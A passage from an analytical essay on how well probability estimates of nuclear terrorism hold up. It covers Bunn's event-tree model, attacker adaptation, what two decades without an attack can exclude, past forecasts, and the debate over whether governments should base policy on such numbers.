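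A small estimate can be trustworthy even if the argument for it might be wrong, as long as P(X | not A) is also tiny. For example, a faulty proof that a lottery ticket will lose doesn't make the ticket likely to win. Doubt also lowers high estimates. Someone who gives Bunn and Mueller equal chances of being right should put the risk per decade at about 15%, half of Bunn's figure. Either way, using the formula requires an estimate of P(X | not A), which is usually as uncertain as the original estimate.

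### Attackers who change their plans

Bunn's model is an event tree, which divides a process into steps and gives each one a fixed probability. Engineers use event trees to assess nuclear reactors, but terrorists, unlike reactor parts, change their methods in response to new safeguards. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but Downes and Hobbs cite research which found that terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination instead, with a similar loss of life.

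In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council objected that the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism required experts to state in advance how likely terrorists were to choose each course of action. The committee argued that for problems this complex, such probabilities "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters".

Suppose, using Bunn's figures, that better staff screening cuts the success rate of insider theft from 30% to 5%. The risk of nuclear terrorism per decade falls from 29% to 19% if terrorists keep choosing their routes as before, but only to 25% if those who would have used insiders turn to the black market instead. An analyst who ignored this switch would credit the screening with more than twice its real effect.

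An analyst can avoid guessing which routes attackers will choose by assuming that they always take the best one. On Bunn's original figures, they would always use insiders, and the risk per decade would be 41%. This assumption probably overstates how well attackers choose, since Bunn notes that outsiders know little about a site's precautions against its own staff. The analyst also has to assume what attackers want, and experts disagree about that too.

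Adaptation can also reduce the nuclear risk. Bunn expects groups to make fewer attempts when success looks unlikely, and he assumes a 20% drop in attempts when he calculates the effect of better security. Mueller quotes a memo from an al-Qaeda laptop that advised members to use the weapons they had and not to despair over those they couldn't get. Some of the danger then shifts to ordinary bombs and guns, which a model of nuclear terrorism leaves out.

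### Defences that improve

Defences also changed after 2006, while applying a risk of 3.4% a year for ten years assumes that they stayed the same. Governments spent billions of dollars on nuclear security in the six years before the last Nuclear Security Summit in 2016, according to Downes and Hobbs, and reduced their use of highly enriched uranium.

Whether the yearly risk declines matters more in longer forecasts. If it starts at 3.4% and falls by a tenth every year, the total risk over the first decade is 20%, compared with 29% if the yearly risk stays constant. Over fifty years, the figures are 29% and 82%. A chart in an essay published by NDU Press (2018) shows that a constant risk of 10% a year makes an attack almost certain within fifty years. The arithmetic is correct, but the chart, like Sotos's model, assumes that the yearly risk never declines.

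Spending on defence does not guarantee that the risk will fall, though. Bunn points out that no binding global rules govern nuclear security, so it varies widely between countries, and that thieves are most likely to target the weakest sites and to succeed there. Improving a hundred well-guarded sites may therefore reduce the risk less than improving one poorly guarded one. Attackers can also recruit more people and buy better weapons, and nobody knows how capable they could become. An analyst who assumes that security will steadily improve needs a reason to think that the improvements will reach the weakest sites and outpace the attackers.

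### What a clean record can exclude

No terrorist has exploded a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since Bunn published his model. At 95% confidence, this rules out only a yearly risk above about 14%, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of twenty years without such an attack. A common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of years, gives 15%. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% would take about 300 years without an attack.

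The record still shifts the odds a little. The chance of getting through the twenty years without an attack was 50% if Bunn's 3.4% was right, and nearly 100% if Mueller was right. Someone who thought in 2006 that the two were equally likely to be right should now give Bunn a one-in-three chance of being right. The shift should be smaller if better security prevented an attack that would otherwise have happened.

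Adding earlier quiet decades would not help much. If Bunn is right that before the late 1980s no group both wanted a bomb and could hope to get one, the previous forty years are no evidence of how such a group would fare. Failed attempts are more informative. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) recounts that Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried and failed to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian technology. If all of Bunn's three to six known attempts failed to obtain material, they rule out a success rate at this step above 63% (for three attempts) or 39% (for six), and his estimate of 20% is well below both limits.

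A clean record is even less informative once the pool of capable actors grows. Suppose 1,000 actors could carry out a project and twenty years pass without a catastrophe. By the rule of thumb, we can exclude a per-actor risk above 1.5 in 10,000 a year. If the project then becomes cheap enough for 10,000 actors, the yearly risk of catastrophe could be as high as 78% with the per-actor risk still within that limit. This also assumes that the newcomers are, on average, no more dangerous than the original thousand.

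### How past forecasts fared

The warnings about nuclear weapons that Mueller collected have a poor record. When China tested a bomb in 1964, the director of the CIA called nuclear war "almost inevitable". In the early 1970s the physicist Theodore Taylor thought it was already too late to stop people making a few bombs "here and there, now and then". But Mueller chose these examples to make a point, and reassuring forecasts have failed too. Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" only twelve years before Hiroshima.

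Forecasts with numbers are easier to check. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar polled selected security experts, whose average estimate was a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred in that time. Bunn also arrived at 29% and says the match was a coincidence. A news report listed by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), an American research laboratory, attributed the danger partly to the spread of nuclear weapons to four more countries, so the poll question seems to have covered attacks by states as well as terrorists.

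The absence of an attack counts only slightly against the experts, since their 29% forecast left a 71% chance of no attack. Each decade without an attack favours a forecast of 3% per decade over one of 29% by a ratio of only 1.4 to 1, so it would take almost a century without an attack to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Combining the forecasts of Allison, Lugar's experts and Bunn would not speed this up, because they all concerned much the same event in overlapping years.

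In 2002, the astronomer Martin Rees made a similar forecast about biology, predicting that bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker later bet against him. COVID-19 began within the period and caused far more than a million casualties, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory accident or spread naturally from animals, so we don't know whether Rees was right. Even a forecast with a clear number and a deadline can end without a clear result.

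### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on such probabilities at all. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters can base a probability on the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory, or personal judgement. Insurers have records of millions of car accidents, and astronomers can use physics to predict an asteroid's path. Forecasters have no such record or theory for human extinction caused by AI, so they must rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting figures as guesses presented with false precision.

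A forecaster's good record on other questions does not solve this problem. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 possible disasters a 1% chance when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Most likely none happens, and the forecaster gets an excellent score despite overestimating each chance by a factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, which someone's private estimate does not provide. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

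Downes and Hobbs reach a similar conclusion about nuclear terrorism. Analysts of ordinary terrorism have records of thousands of attacks, but there are no records of a terrorist nuclear explosion, so experience in the field can't make an analyst's probabilities reliable. Downes and Hobbs compare the problem to estimating the chance of an alien invasion. That comparison goes too far, because people have stolen nuclear material and terrorists have tried to buy it, whereas there is no similar evidence about aliens.

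Defenders of the numbers reply that every decision about a risk depends on some view of its probability, stated or not. Johns Hopkins APL observes that the arguments for missile defence and for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals both depend heavily on the judgement that deterrence is unreliable, which people usually make by intuition. The investor Warren Buffett concluded that nuclear terrorism was virtually inevitable and, NDU Press reports, forbade his companies to insure against it. Spending decisions also imply a probability. A government that spends $1 billion a year to halve the chance of a $4 trillion loss, and considers this good value, is treating the yearly risk as at least 1 in 2,000.

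This reply shows that governments cannot avoid probabilities, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate accurate. Publishing a number can do harm if officials forget how uncertain it is, and Downes and Hobbs complain that such figures appear in government testimony. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when someone offers a single figure as the main justification for a costly or coercive policy. It is much weaker against a range given with its assumptions, which critics can examine, unlike an official's unstated hunch.

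*A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* argues that the consequences of an attack would be so terrible that the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance is relatively unimportant in deciding how to respond. Vice President Dick Cheney went further, saying that even a "one percent chance" of a terrorist developing a nuclear weapon had to be treated as a certainty (quoted in Jenkins and Lauder 2016, *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat*).

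The first of these arguments is right about cheap precautions. By Bunn's estimate, even a 1% risk per decade means an expected loss of $4 billion a year, which would justify paying for a lot of guards and fences. At 20%, the expected loss is $80 billion a year. A programme that removed the whole risk for $30 billion a year would therefore be well worth its cost at 20%, but not at 1%. Cheney's rule would justify spending a hundred times as much as a 1% risk warrants.

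Mueller is especially worried about overreaction. He argues that the sanctions and then the war meant to keep Saddam Hussein's Iraq from getting nuclear weapons each probably killed more people than the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. He also thinks some risks are low enough to accept, and points out that Americans don't worry about British submarines, though their missiles could kill millions of Americans. At one chance in a million per attempt and six attempts per decade, the expected loss from nuclear terrorism is only about $23 million per decade. The case for ignoring the risk therefore depends on Mueller's estimate as much as the case for urgent action depends on Bunn's.

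### Comparing policies and locating disagreements

Analysts can still use a model to compare policies even though the total risk is uncertain. A measure that halves the chance of making a bomb roughly halves the risk, whether the risk was 29% or 0.29%. Uncertainty about the number of groups or attempts affects all such measures alike, so it does not change their ranking.

President George W. Bush called hostile states the likeliest source of such weapons for terrorists, a belief that Bunn describes as fundamental to the case for invading Iraq. In Bunn's model, states supply only 5% of the successes, and closing that route completely would lower the risk per decade from 29% to 28%. States would account for half of all successes only if an approach to one succeeded 95% of the time instead of 5%. Bunn explains that even a hostile government would probably refuse, because it would be giving its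 most powerful weapon to people it could not control and would face overwhelming retaliation if investigators traced the bomb back to it. His 5% success rate could be several times too low without changing the conclusion that better security at nuclear sites deserves priority. Errors of that size could, however, reverse the comparison between his two policies, whose results differ by only one percentage point.

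A model can also show which uncertain input matters most. The number of groups is probably one or two, which changes the risk by about a factor of two. The yearly chance that a group makes an attempt might be from 10% to 40%, a factor of four. But experts disagree far more about whether terrorists could build a bomb once they had the material. Bunn gives them a 40% chance, and cites a 1977 US government study which concluded that a small group might manage it with modest equipment. Mueller cites two senior physicists at a Swiss government laboratory who think the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". If the chance is 1 in 1,000 and Bunn's other inputs stay the same, the risk per decade drops from 29% to less than 0.1%.

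Downes and Hobbs reject the totals but recommend using models to find disagreements that deserve more research. Weapons designers don't have to wait for an attack to study how hard it is to build a crude bomb, although they could not safely publish much of what they found.
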